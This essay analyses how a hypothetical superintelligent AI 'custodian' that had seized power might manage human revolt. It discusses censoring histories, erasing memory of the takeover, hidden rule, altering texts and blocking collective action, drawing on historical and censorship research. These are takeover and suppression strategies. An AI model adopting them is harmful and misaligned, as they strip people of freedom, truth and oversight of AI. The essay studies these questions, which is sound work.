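Real people don't always consider how similar two rulers are before copying a revolt. King Louis Philippe of France fell on 24 February 1848. Protests began in the German state of Baden three days later and reached Munich on 6 March, Vienna on 13 March and Berlin on 18 March. The political scientist Weyland points out in *Making Waves* that revolt spread almost as fast as the news from Paris.

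He attributes this to two mental shortcuts. People give too much weight to vivid events and draw firm conclusions from a single case that resembles their own. The French had brought down a king, so people elsewhere concluded they could bring down their own princes. But the rulers of central and eastern Europe still commanded their armies, and soon used them to suppress the protests and withdraw their concessions. The main lasting gains came in Denmark, Piedmont and, to a lesser extent, the Netherlands, where rulers made reforms before anyone could force them to.

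Later waves of revolt were slower and more successful. Weyland attributes this to the mass parties and trade unions that had developed in the meantime. After the Russian revolutions of 1917, party and union leaders in central Europe calmed the early unrest because they thought it was wrong to challenge their governments in the middle of a world war. These leaders had better information and more experience than their followers, and relied less on mental shortcuts.

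Weyland (2012) argues in *The Arab Spring* that the revolts of 2011 followed the pattern of 1848. When Tunisia's dictator fell, people across the Arab world rashly concluded that they could bring down their own rulers, often in countries where their prospects were much worse. Repression had left these societies without strong organisations whose leaders could advise them. By this reasoning, a custodian that banned political organisations would make hasty revolts more likely, since people would have no experienced leaders to tell them to wait.

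In *The Surprising Rationality behind the Diffusion of Mass Uprisings*, a reply to Weyland, the political scientists Bochsler, Freyburg and Ruth-Lovell dispute how rash the protesters were. The failures of 1848 don't settle whether joining was rash. The woman in the example is right to join when she puts the chance of success at 14.1%, even though the revolt is about six times more likely to fail than to succeed. People in Berlin may have known they would probably lose and thought it worth trying. Weyland's stronger evidence is the speed of the revolts, which left little time to find out whether the king of Prussia was as weak as the king of France.

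### Why victories over humans say little about an AI

Every ruler whom rebels have overthrown was human and needed other people's obedience. A careful reader in custody would notice this. Learning how Haitians defeated the French would tell her very little about her chances against a superintelligence, just as the woman in the example learns almost nothing from the fall of a ruler unlike her own.

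Even a large increase in a person's estimate of a revolt's chances wouldn't change whether she joined if the estimate started low enough. Suppose she puts the chance of success at one in a billion, and a stirring history makes her think it is five times higher. She still wouldn't take part unless victory were worth at least 200 million times what she would lose by joining.

Weyland's findings suggest that many readers would be less careful. If people in 1848 could overlook the difference between a king who had lost control of his capital and one who still had an army, people in custody might overlook the difference between a king and a superintelligence. Hobbes similarly worried about young men who read of ancient victories and forgot the civil wars.

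Histories of successful revolts might lead to more riots, but probably not to more secret attempts to build a rival AI, because those require patience and a realistic view of the odds. A custodian AI that cared only about its own safety would gain little from removing the histories, unless it feared that a rash revolt might conceal a serious one.

If the AI also cared about its subjects, it would have a better reason to ban these histories, since they might inspire a hopeless revolt in which thousands of people were hurt. But most of the harm would depend on how the AI responded. With enough drones, it could stop a crowd without killing anyone. This gentleness would make joining a revolt less dangerous and so encourage more people to try, but an AI that could not lose might accept that.

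### Why a custodian might keep the failures

A custodian could remove histories of successful revolts and keep those of failed ones. Its libraries might still describe how the Romans crucified six thousand of Spartacus's followers, but have nothing on the Haitian Revolution. The Spanish did something similar in Peru when they displayed the remains of the rebel leader Túpac Amaru II and banned the book that had inspired him, Garcilaso de la Vega's *Royal Commentaries of the Incas*.

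In the example, someone who has read one book about a successful revolt and nine about failed ones decides to join a revolt. If the custodian removes only the book about the success, she stays at home. Adding more books about failures would have much less effect.

It is plausible that reading about failed revolts puts people off revolting, but there is little direct evidence for this, and the Indian case counts against it. For fifty years, British authors had described 1857 as a mutiny that their side had crushed. Savarkar used their books as sources for a history that turned the failed revolt into an inspiration. *Indian War of Independence 1857*, a page on a website run by his admirers, records that he spent days and months in the British government's own India Office Library. In the introduction to *The Indian War of Independence of 1857*, Savarkar (1909) wrote that he was surprised to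 find "the brilliance of a War of Independence" in the mutiny.

The first Túpac Amaru lost too, and two centuries later another rebel took his name. An account of a defeat may make a reader think she is less likely to succeed, but still give her someone to honour. An AI custodian that kept such accounts as a warning would therefore risk readers admiring the rebels.

The failed revolts most useful to the custodian would be those against the custodian itself, because a careful reader could not dismiss them as involving a different kind of ruler. But a full account would help later rebels see what had gone wrong and give them names to remember. The custodian might therefore announce that a revolt had failed without saying who had taken part or what they had tried to do. People who knew that it had removed the histories of successful revolts would have reason to doubt the announcement, because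 they would expect it to report a failure whatever had happened.

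## Memory of the takeover and of the world before it

An AI custodian could keep records of every earlier revolution in its libraries and still want people to forget its own seizure of power. It might also want them to forget that humans used to govern themselves. How much the AI would gain from their forgetting depends on what they already believe about it.

### What people might know about their ruler

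In open custody, people know that an AI seized power. The custodian hides nothing about the takeover, although it may hide its weaknesses. The motive for revolt is strongest under this kind of custody, because people know that nobody agreed to the AI's rule. If about half of humanity died in the takeover, as Greenblatt guesses, nearly every survivor would also have lost someone. But openness lets the custodian announce its rules and the penalties for breaking them.

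In accepted custody, people know that an AI rules them but believe it has a right to. The custodian has to hide how it got its power. It might claim that human governments handed over control by treaty, or that it rescued humanity from a war it had started. Witnesses might not contradict it. A woman who survived an engineered plague knows that her family died of a disease, but probably not who released it. If she believes the custodian's story, she has no past wrong to hold against it. She might still complain that it governs badly or object, as Sparrow does, to living at its mercy. But if the truth came out, she would resent the lie as well as the takeover.

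In hidden custody, people don't know that the AI exists. Human officials appear to govern and may think they do. The custodian has to hide its machines, its interventions and the reason certain research never succeeds. Nobody can plan a revolt against a ruler they have never heard of, and a revolt against the human officials would do it little harm. But a hidden custodian can't deter anyone. An engineer who doesn't know that a superintelligence forbids new AIs may start building one out of curiosity or to make money. Any capable inventor might try this, whereas in open custody only people willing to defy the custodian would. The hidden custodian would have to make every such project fail without anybody noticing a pattern.

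Open custody therefore requires the least suppression. A custodian would have reason to prefer one of the others only if people's memory of the takeover was dangerous to it and it could make them forget.

### Machiavelli on cities that were once free

Niccolò Machiavelli thought such memories were very dangerous to a conqueror. In chapter 5 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, he gave rulers three ways to hold a conquered city that had lived under its own laws: destroy it, live there themselves, or leave it its laws and govern through a small group of friendly citizens. The Spartans tried the third in Athens and Thebes and lost both. Machiavelli warned that anyone who takes a free city and does not destroy it should expect it to destroy him. Its people can always rebel in the name of liberty and their old institutions, and unless the ruler scatters the population, neither time nor good treatment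 will make them forget these. He thought people used to obeying a prince were easier to hold once the prince's family was dead, because they don't know how to live without a prince.

His example of a city that remembered was Pisa, which Florence conquered in 1406 and which rebelled in 1494. A Pisan who was ten at the conquest would have been 98 by then, so almost none of the rebels could have remembered independence personally. The memory had been passed down in some form, but the Pisans rebelled when a French army marched into Italy and Florence could not stop them.

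Later events fit his claim less well. Florence retook Pisa in 1509, with Machiavelli helping to run the campaign, and Pisa stayed under Florentine and then Tuscan rule for about 350 years. Florence had been a republic for centuries when the Medici family made themselves its dukes in the 1530s. Exiles fought to restore the republic and lost, and the Medici ruled until their line died out in 1737. Florentines had not forgotten their republic. Duke Cosimo even asked Benedetto Varchi, a historian who had supported the republic, to write an account of its last years, though nobody printed the book until 1721.

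These are only two cities, but they suggest that people can remember freedom for generations without being able to recover it. Machiavelli also gave conquerors the option of living in the city instead of destroying it, because a ruler who lives there sees trouble as it starts. A custodian with drones beside every person would be present everywhere, so it could follow this advice without making anyone forget anything.

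Memory of the old world might even help a generous custodian. People who remembered self-government would also remember cancer, poverty and war. If the custodian had ended all three, people who read an honest history of the twentieth century would find some reasons to be content, along with a reason to want their freedom back.

### What families pass on

The best evidence on how long a grievance survives comes from peoples whom Stalin's government attacked. In May 1944 the Soviet authorities deported the Crimean Tatars, a Muslim minority, to Central Asia, and many died on the way. For *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*, Lupu and Peisakhin (2017) surveyed three generations of the same families in 2014 to learn how this affected descendants who had never suffered persecution themselves. The authorities had deported all the Tatars, but some families lost more relatives than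 others, largely by chance, so the researchers could compare their descendants. Young people from the families that had suffered more identified more strongly as Tatars, were more hostile to Russia and participated more in politics.

Parents and grandparents seem to have taught them this, sometimes by talking directly about what had happened. Although the Soviet government controlled the schools and newspapers for most of those seventy years, Lupu concludes that "victim identities are extremely persistent in families". Rozenas, Schutte and Zhukov (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Violence*, found a similar pattern in western Ukraine, where Stalin's security services deported more than 250,000 people to put down a nationalist revolt. The communities that suffered more went on to oppose political forces they associated with the perpetrators.

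People outside the victims' families may remember the same events differently. According to Public Seminar, only 30% of college-age respondents in 2004 called the Tatars' deportation unfair and criminal. The figure comes from a passage about prejudice against Tatars in Crimea, so some of the other 70% may have known about the deportation and approved of it.

A violent takeover would leave far more witnesses than the deportation did. The Tatars were a small minority, so most Soviet families had no relative who could tell them about it. After a takeover that killed billions, every child would have parents or grandparents who had lived through it. A quiet takeover would be easier to forget, because if an AI gained control by slowly becoming indispensable to governments and companies, there might be no single terrible event for people to describe.

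### Whether a remembered defeat discourages revolt

Remembering the takeover might also make people afraid, because they would know that eight billion humans with armies and nuclear weapons had lost. If a custodian erased this memory, it would remove the best evidence of its own strength.

*Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) tested a similar idea on the famine that killed more than three million people in Soviet Ukraine between 1932 and 1934. Officials responded to a poor harvest by confiscating food and stopping villagers from leaving to look for more. The study followed 386 districts over eight decades to see whether those with more famine deaths later showed more opposition to Moscow.

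Districts with more deaths might have differed from the rest in other ways, so Rozenas and Zhukov used the weather of 1931 and 1932 to estimate the effect of the deaths themselves. Bad weather reduced the harvest, officials punished villages that missed their quotas, and more people died. The weather was otherwise unlikely to affect how the villagers' grandchildren voted. The table gives the effect of doubling a district's famine deaths, in standard deviations, a measure of how far the districts typically differed from the average.

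| Period | Sign of opposition to Moscow | Could Moscow punish it? | Effect of doubling famine deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Few camps of pro-Soviet partisans | Mostly not, under German occupation | +0.77 |
| 1946–58 | Votes against the only candidate | Yes | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Anti-Soviet protests | Less and less reliably | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Votes against pro-Russian parties | No | +0.36 |
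| 2009–13 | Protests under a pro-Russian president | No | +0.50 |

The districts that had suffered most looked the most loyal while Moscow could punish people, but became the most hostile when it could not. The two results for protests are the least certain, because a simple comparison that leaves out the weather finds almost no link between protests and famine deaths. But a 2017 survey in eastern Ukraine found a similar pattern. People whose relatives had died in the famine were more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups, except in towns those groups had recently held for about three months.

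A mature custodian could always punish its subjects, so these findings suggest it might do better to let them remember the takeover. But fear did not change what the Ukrainian villagers thought. On Rozenas and Zhukov's account, they hid their resentment until it was safe to express it. A custodian could ignore hidden resentment if it was sure it would never weaken, but one that planned for a billion years and worried about a war among its own AIs might not want subjects who were waiting for a chance to act against it.

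The study also measures only acts that the authorities could see or count, so it is weak evidence about secret attempts to build a rival AI, which would endanger a custodian far more than riots would.

### What young people in China know about 1989

Families don't always pass on what they saw. On the night of 3 June 1989 and the next morning, Chinese soldiers killed hundreds or perhaps thousands of people in Beijing while clearing protesters from the area around Tiananmen Square. The government has censored the subject ever since. About 25 years later, the journalist Louisa Lim showed 100 students at four Beijing universities the Tank Man photograph, in which a lone protester blocks a column of tanks. Only 15 recognised it as a picture of Beijing in 1989, according to GBH's *For many of China’s youth, June 4 may as well be just another day* (2014). Nineteen thought it was a military parade,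 and others suggested Kosovo or South Korea.

This informal test probably makes the students look more ignorant than they were. Contributors to Columbia Journalism Review point out that the picture is not necessarily an icon in China, so a person may know what happened without recognising the picture. Fear also affects the answers. When an Australian broadcaster asked young people in Beijing about the anniversary in 2019, several students ran away as soon as they heard the question, presumably because they knew enough to be afraid of it.

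Other reports describe partial knowledge more often than complete ignorance. Human Rights Watch's *Massacre erased* (2019) notes that few of the young Chinese who have heard of the protests know how large they were or how brutally the army ended them. In Index on Censorship's *The memory that refuses to die* (2026), a participant in the 1989 protests recalls that in 2013 a student asked whether the army had really opened fire or whether that was Western propaganda. The student had heard the true account but had learned to doubt it, either from others or on his own.

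People can also infer from the ban itself that something happened. A first-year student quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Chinese youth are ignorant of Tiananmen Square protest* said he was interested, but knew only that "it cannot be talked about". Radio Free Asia's *China's young netizens share how they learned about 1989 Tiananmen Massacre* collected Twitter replies from people who had overheard a remark or met a witness and then looked for the rest. One of them, a member of the Communist Youth League born after 2000, said their father had once let slip that Deng Xiaoping killed many students there. China blocks Twitter, so these people had already learned to get around the censors, and the way they found out is probably not typical.

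Nobody knows what share of young Chinese have heard of the killings, because an honest survey would endanger its respondents. Most Chinese families had nobody in Beijing that night and so, unlike the Crimean Tatars, had no witness of their own. Parents who did know had reason to think that silence would protect their children. A custodian might get the same silence by making people afraid for their children, but this would be harder if every family had a witness.

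### Memorial and the history of Soviet repression

Russia is trying to restrict a history that its people could discuss freely for about thirty years. Much of the research came from Memorial, which the physicist and human rights campaigner Andrei Sakharov helped to found in 1989. It documented Stalin's victims and present-day political prisoners. In December 2021 Russian courts ordered its two main bodies to close, and the next year it shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declared Memorial "extremist" on 9 April 2026, after a single closed hearing. Anyone who takes part in its work now faces up to 12 years in prison. According to OC Media's *Russia labels Memorial ‘extremist organisation’*, Memorial's lawyers advised people in Russia not to search for its materials and to delete bookmarks to its websites.

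The Russian news outlet Verstka's *«Мерзкое время». Как российская власть стирает память о сталинских репрессиях* (2026) examined 82 museums that had covered Soviet repression. It counted 11 museums or memorial sites that the authorities had closed, mothballed or repurposed in four and a half years. Almost all the surviving museums of memory censor their exhibitions and tours. The Gulag History Museum in Moscow shut in November 2024, officially because of fire safety. Its building now holds a museum of Nazi crimes against Soviet citizens, as The Insider's *FSB-initiated museum of “genocide of the Soviet people” opens* describes. Verstka found that the trees in the old museum's garden are still there, but the signs that linked them to places of repression are gone.

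The Russian government has not tried to make people forget Stalin's victims altogether. In October 2026, according to The Insider's *Independent commemorations mark Day of Remembrance for victims of Soviet repression*, city authorities approved ceremonies in Kirov and Veliky Novgorod, and officials joined mourners in St Petersburg. Police in Moscow detained a woman who had brought flowers to a monument. Valery Fadeev, who chairs the president's human rights council, told ИА Регнум in *«Не изымать трагические страницы»* that the state does not intend to remove tragic pages from history. He also said some records remain closed, including some on the troikas, panels that condemned people within a day and had them shot the next day.

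The Solovetsky Stone, a memorial to victims of repression, stands outside the headquarters of the FSB, the security service that descends from Stalin's secret police. Теляшев (2026), in *Фадеев*, quotes Fadeev as saying that people use the stone to blame today's FSB officers for "other people's sins". Fadeev would like to move it across Moscow. His complaint suggests that Russians may mourn the dead as long as they don't draw conclusions about the present government. An AI in accepted custody might similarly let people grieve for everyone who died in the takeover, and suppress only the evidence that it had killed them.

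It is too early to know how well the Russian measures will work, since many adults learned this history when it was legal. Some also still commemorate it at home. A local historian told Кавказский узел (*Перенос в Волгограде акций ко дню памяти жертв репрессий в онлайн*, 2026) that he no longer goes to public ceremonies in Volgograd or speaks openly about current events. But relatives and close friends still gather at his house, as they have for thirty years, and drink to the ancestors Stalin killed.

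### How long it takes for the last witness to die

A custodian that waited long enough would have no witnesses to silence. Suppose people remember the takeover only if they were at least ten at the time, and they live to 90. The last witnesses would then die 80 years after the takeover. A child who heard the story at ten from one of them could repeat it for another 80 years, so after 160 years nobody alive would have heard it from a witness.

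Most of the memory would fade sooner than this, because most witnesses are older than ten at the time and few parents can retell a story as vividly as the person who lived it. Jan Assmann, an Egyptologist who studied how societies remember, thought that memories people share in everyday talk last about 80 to 100 years. The Crimean Tatars' grievance was still strong after 70 years and the effect of the Ukrainian famine after more than 80, so neither study followed a memory until only texts preserved it.

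Families can preserve a story for much longer if they turn it into a custom. Jews have retold the escape from Egypt at Passover for well over two thousand years. After that long, nobody can check the story against a witness. An AI custodian that disliked one detail could try to change it, but would have to do so in every household.

Texts would be easier to control than the memories that grandparents pass on. A custodian that controlled every copy of a book could alter a page in all of them at once, and no one would remember the original wording. It could also destroy the last copies, as happened to histories from the states that Qin conquered. Even texts that it left alone would become harder to read as language changed. Machiavelli suggested in his *Discourses* that the early Christians failed to wipe out the memory of pagan Rome because they had to go on using Latin. Few English speakers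 today can read the English of a thousand years ago without training. If people in custody could no longer read the languages of the twenty-first century, they would depend on translators, and the custodian might be the only one.

### What longer lives would change

An AI that cared about people might cure ageing, which would leave the witnesses alive. With the same assumptions as before, the waiting time grows with the length of life:

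| How long people live | Last witnesses die | Last people to have met a witness die |
|---|---|---|
| 90 years | 80 years after the takeover | 160 years after |
| 150 years | 140 years after | 280 years after |
| 1,000 years | 990 years after | 1,980 years after |

If people did not age, they would die only from accidents and the like. Half the witnesses would still be alive after nearly 700 years if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year. The last would die after about 20,000 years if there were a billion to begin with.

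A custodian could then get rid of the witnesses by withholding the cure for aging and letting them die of old age. An AI that kept humans only to show them to a trading partner might accept this, unless the partner objected. An AI that cared about humans would be less willing to let a billion people die to protect its reputation, so it is more likely to live with people who remember what it did, unless it had hidden the truth from them at the time.

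Longer lives would also slow the process that de la Boétie described, in which people born under a tyrant assume that things have always been this way. If few people died, the custodian might allow few births, and most of the population could be older than its rule. It is hard to guess whether they would still be angry centuries later, because nobody has lived that long. A 500-year-old woman might remember the takeover about as clearly as most people remember being four, and an AI could also plant false memories of it. She might have forgiven the custodian after centuries of good treatment, or she might still be waiting for a chance to resist it.

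### How a ban on technology spreads into history

Even a custodian that did not care what people thought of it might have a technical reason to edit history. It might want to stop people from ever building another computer. Computers appear throughout the records of the later twentieth century, including newspapers, company accounts, films and descriptions of the Moon landings, so the custodian might decide it had to censor all of these.

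The worry is that knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it could exist. He wrote that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime uranium project, had a chance to show this in August 1945. The British were holding him and nine colleagues in a country house full of hidden microphones when the radio announced the bombing of Hiroshima. At first he did not believe the bomb was atomic. About a week later, with little to go on except the news, he gave his colleagues a lecture that explained roughly how an atomic bomb could work. But the news helped someone who had studied uranium for years and already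 knew most of the physics.

Lecturing on a bomb is also much easier than making one. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designers rely on unwritten skill and judgement, which they learn by working beside experienced people. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they did not test a copy until 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Britain, which had sent scientists to work on the American project, did not test a bomb until 1952. Both countries took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Shortages of uranium and plutonium explain part of the delay, but MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that missing skill mattered too. They argued that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would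 die out and people would have to reinvent them.

The same is probably true of advanced computer chips, which depend on the experience of thousands of engineers. A custodian that closed the factories could wait for this skill to disappear as the engineers died, without censoring what history books say about computers. If it cured ageing, it would have to monitor the engineers instead. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies that people could develop the lost skill again over a few centuries, so the custodian would gain only a delay. But they would need factories to practise in, which the custodian could see.

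Wiener's argument has another weakness where custody is open or accepted, because people there already know that a superintelligence is possible, since one governs them. Removing computers from the history of the twentieth century would not hide this unless the custodian had also persuaded its subjects that nobody built it, for instance by posing as a god.

A custodian that banned only tools would still have to remove information about how people built AI, and some of that information is also history. A single sentence saying that engineers trained large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text could save a later inventor decades of false starts, but it also belongs in any good account of how the takeover happened. The gaps in the history of the AI's origins could be small. A reader might learn who built it, why they were in a hurry and which warnings they ignored,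 but not what method they used.

Readers may learn something from a gap in the published record. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. An AI custodian can prevent such guesses by announcing what it has removed and why, but only if it rules openly.

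In accepted custody, the custodian needs a cover story for the missing technology. It might say that humans gave up computers after a terrible war, and that it now enforces their decision. People may not believe such a story even when part of it is true. Soviet officials concealed the Ukrainian famine, and Rozenas and Zhukov report that local people took the denials as further proof of guilt. Bad weather had made the famine worse in some districts, but when researchers asked Ukrainians about it in 2017, those who lived where the weather had been worst were the least willing to blame natural causes.

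Hidden custody would take much more editing of the historical record. If people had read about computers, they would wonder why nobody could make one any more, and some would try. The custodian would have to remove computers from the record, along with whatever depended on them, such as space probes, mobile phones and most of the world economy after about 1970. It would also have to clear away physical evidence, including satellites in high orbits, which can stay up for millions of years. An amateur with a good telescope can see some of them. It would be simpler to discard the last century or two of history and let people believe that civilisation had never got beyond steam engines. A ban that began with computers would then deprive people of nearly everything written since their great-grandparents' time, including poetry.

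## Shared knowledge and collective action

Someone who has read Locke, hates her ruler and believes that revolts sometimes succeed will usually stay at home if she expects nobody to join her. Her knowledge of other people's opinions may therefore matter to a ruler as much as her own opinions do. If so, instead of banning books, an AI custodian might be able to let people read whatever they liked but stop them from finding out that their neighbours had read the same things and drawn the same conclusions.

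### Why discontent stays hidden

In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, told close associates the next spring that the Shah would put down the unrest. In a speech in Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would die before revolution came to Russia, and the Tsar fell within two months.

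Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used these cases to argue that people who dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, everyone has a private preference *x*, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and publicly supports one side or the other. Supporting a side is more rewarding when more people support it, but people feel more discomfort the further their public position is from their private preference. Nobody considers which side would govern better, because one person's support is too small to change the result.

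Kuran doesn't specify the exact size of the rewards and the discomfort. If both rise in simple proportion and count equally, a person switches to the opposition once she expects its share of public support to exceed 1 − *x*. If her *x* is 0.9, she switches when she expects that share to exceed 10%, and if it is 0.6, she waits until she expects more than 40%. If everyone in a country had an *x* of 0.6, they would all privately prefer the opposition but wait for others to move first, and the government would seem to have no opponents.

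Telling each citizen the truth in private might not be enough for them to act together. A woman who got a secret letter revealing that her neighbours opposed the government would not know whether they had got one too, so their discontent would not yet be common knowledge. Melting Asphalt's *Common Knowledge* calls what everyone knows only privately "closeted knowledge", and gives the example of North Korea, where every citizen might know from experience that the regime is terrible.

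Public ceremonies can turn private knowledge into common knowledge. In *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, Chwe (1998) argued that people usually explain such practices by their meaning and overlook the fact that they are public. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* illustrates his idea with a president's inauguration. Everyone who watches it knows that everyone else is watching, so nobody has to wonder whether the others know who is president. Chwe thinks rallies can also create common knowledge among rebels.

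In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe also describes a soap opera that seemed to influence people only when they heard it over a village loudspeaker or in community meetings. A political book might work the same way. People who each read Locke alone would form private opinions, but if they heard a chapter together in a square, they would also see who else approved of it.

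### Ten people and a protest

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied what happens when people watch each other before deciding. One of his examples is a riot. The police are less likely to catch any one rioter when the riot is larger, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before she will.

In a hypothetical group of ten people, Ana will protest alone. Ben will join once one other person has, Carla once two have, and so on up to Jan, who waits for the other nine. Ana goes out, Ben follows her, Carla follows them, and eventually all ten are protesting.

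If Ben were slightly more cautious and waited for two people instead of one, Ana would protest alone. Ben and Carla would each join her if the other did, but neither would go first. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the protest would shrink from ten people to one.

| The group | How many protest |
|---|---|
| Thresholds run from 0 to 9 | 10 |
| Ben waits for two people | 1 |
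| Ben waits for two, but Jan now needs only four | 1 |
| Ben waits for two, but everyone hears that two people are already out | 10 |
| Ben waits for two, but somebody joins Ana on impulse | 10 |
| Everyone waits for one person | 0 |

Ideas can change people's thresholds. If Ben read Locke and became willing to follow one person again, all ten would protest. If Jan read Locke and became willing to follow four people instead of nine, nothing would happen, because there would never be four people to follow. The effect of a book depends on who reads it and on everyone else's thresholds, so a custodian could not judge the danger by reading the book.

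Rumours work differently, because people act on the number they believe have joined. If Ben and Carla hear that two people are protesting when only Ana is, they both go out, and then there are three. An anniversary can help people protest together without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler. In Granovetter's example, people can see how many others are out, but Ben might never notice Ana if she protested in a side street on an ordinary Tuesday. If everybody knows the anniversary and the square where people gather, he knows when and where to look.

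Real people also act on impulse or lose their nerve. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little of this randomness to simulated groups and found that the outcome then depended much less on any one person's threshold, because someone else might act on impulse in that person's place. Randomness could even start a protest where nobody was willing to go first, and its effects were stronger in larger groups. So a custodian with millions of subjects could not rely for long on nobody going first.

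### What China's censors removed

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied which posts the Chinese government most wanted to remove. Censors mostly read posts by hand and usually took up to a day to delete them. In the first half of 2011, the researchers used an automated system to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, then kept checking whether each post was still there. About 13% disappeared.

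The researchers then looked for sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each one. When the event involved protests, crowds, people who had organised protests before, or the kind of nationalism that had caused protests, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. For bursts about government policy or other news, the share was slightly lower than at other times.

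Praising or attacking the government made no measurable difference to a post's chance of being censored. Censors removed about 80% of posts on the arrest of the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou, but only about 10% of posts on three sensitive policy subjects. They left up a post that called the one-child policy brutal, and another that accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy and mentioned Tiananmen. But they deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's efforts to compensate people whose homes it demolished.

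After the Fukushima nuclear accident, shoppers in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that its iodine protected people from radiation. The censors removed posts about salt too, although the rumour had nothing to do with politics. The researchers think the censors acted because somebody other than the government was getting large numbers of people to act. They concluded that the Chinese were "individually free but collectively in chains". Pornography and criticism of the censors also attracted heavy censorship throughout the six months.

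This method could not detect posts that websites held back before publishing them, so King, Pan and Roberts submitted their own posts for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts in 2013, randomly assigning which event each account wrote about and which side it took. Writing about a protest or similar event, instead of other news, raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Taking the government's side did not lower that chance.

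The researchers also set up their own social media site and asked the software company's staff how to censor it. They learned that many sites hold posts for review if they contain certain keywords. This worked badly, delaying posts that praised the government's campaign against corruption, because they contained the word "corruption".

King and colleagues think the central government benefits from letting people complain, because it learns which local officials people hate and can replace them before the anger spreads. A custodian with its own cameras and microphones would need such complaints less, though it might still want them if human officials governed for it.

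### Criticism that the censors did not tolerate

The government had asked for some of the criticism that survived censorship. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns inviting public comment on policy proposals. An official who has requested objections to a draft law has little reason to delete them, and leaving them up doesn't show how he would treat unsolicited objections. The paper argues for a more conservative version of the original claim.

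Censors also distinguish between kinds of criticism. In *Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. They tended to tolerate complaints about poor public services but block challenges to the Party's leading role, and they were far more likely to censor criticism that combined the two. In *China's Media Censorship*, Tai (2014) examined 1,403 secret instructions to the media and concluded that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. An essay arguing that nobody had ever consented to the Party's rule might therefore be censored even if it did not call for protest.

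The government has also become stricter since King and colleagues collected their data. In September 2013 China's highest court and prosecutors announced that a defamatory post could bring its author up to three years in prison if users viewed it 5,000 times or reposted it 500 times. In early 2020 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that the messaging service WeChat was blocking criticism of the government's response to the new coronavirus and some neutral references to that response. The next year a court jailed the blogger Qiu Ziming for eight months after he questioned the official account of a border clash with India, though he had not called for a protest.

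Censoring harmless material may even make people more willing to accept censorship. According to PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, the researcher Zirui Yang proposes that citizens come to see censorship as normal once it extends well beyond politics.

The experiment is still good evidence that in 2013 censors were much more likely to remove a post if it was connected with collective action. It doesn't show that criticism was safe, particularly if it questioned the Party's right to rule. The 5,000-view rule combines both concerns, since it punishes people for what they said, but only if enough others saw it.

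### An open library without a reading group

A custodian that feared crowds more than opinions could keep every book in its libraries and forbid commemorations, associations and mass publication. Human rulers have drawn similar distinctions. The tyrants Aristotle describes banned clubs and common meals. Li Si's edict, as Sima Qian reports it, set forced labour as the penalty for keeping the forbidden classics and death for discussing them.

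Someone living under this policy could read about the Haitian Revolution and read Locke, but she could not join a society to discuss them, hear a public lecture or print a thousand copies of her reply. If a million other people had read the same books and come to the same conclusion, she would have no easy way of finding out.

However, it would be hard to run a library without readers learning what others read. A waiting list shows that other people want a book, and worn pages and pencil notes show that others have read it. A list of the most popular titles would show everyone what many others were reading. The custodian might have to lend only clean copies and hide how often people borrowed them. It would also have to decide what to do about schools, because thirty pupils who study the same revolution in the same room all know that the others have studied it.

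The policy would preserve books better than thought. Philosophers and historians improve their work by arguing with each other, and few would write much if they could never have an audience. The custodian could soften the rules, for example by allowing discussions among up to ten people or by publishing new work after a long delay. But people talking in overlapping groups of ten could still spread an opinion across a country, and the members of each group would hear the others agree.

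### When history supplies the date

People who have read the same history book can work out when and where to meet, even if they are forbidden to discuss it. The economist Thomas Schelling once asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had been unable to agree on a place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other choices would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of these. Readers who know about a famous revolt could similarly gather on its anniversary in the square where it began, without anyone calling a meeting.

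Commemorating history can give a government's opponents a time and place to gather, even when the history is not about that government. On 17 November 1989 the Communist authorities in Prague allowed students to commemorate the fiftieth anniversary of a Nazi attack on Czech universities. The Communists also condemned the Nazis, so they had no obvious reason to object. Thousands of people came, the march turned against the government, and the police beat the marchers. A false rumour that a student had died helped bring out much larger crowds, and the Party's leaders resigned a week after the march. The government was already weak, because the Berlin Wall had opened that month and nobody expected Soviet troops to help.

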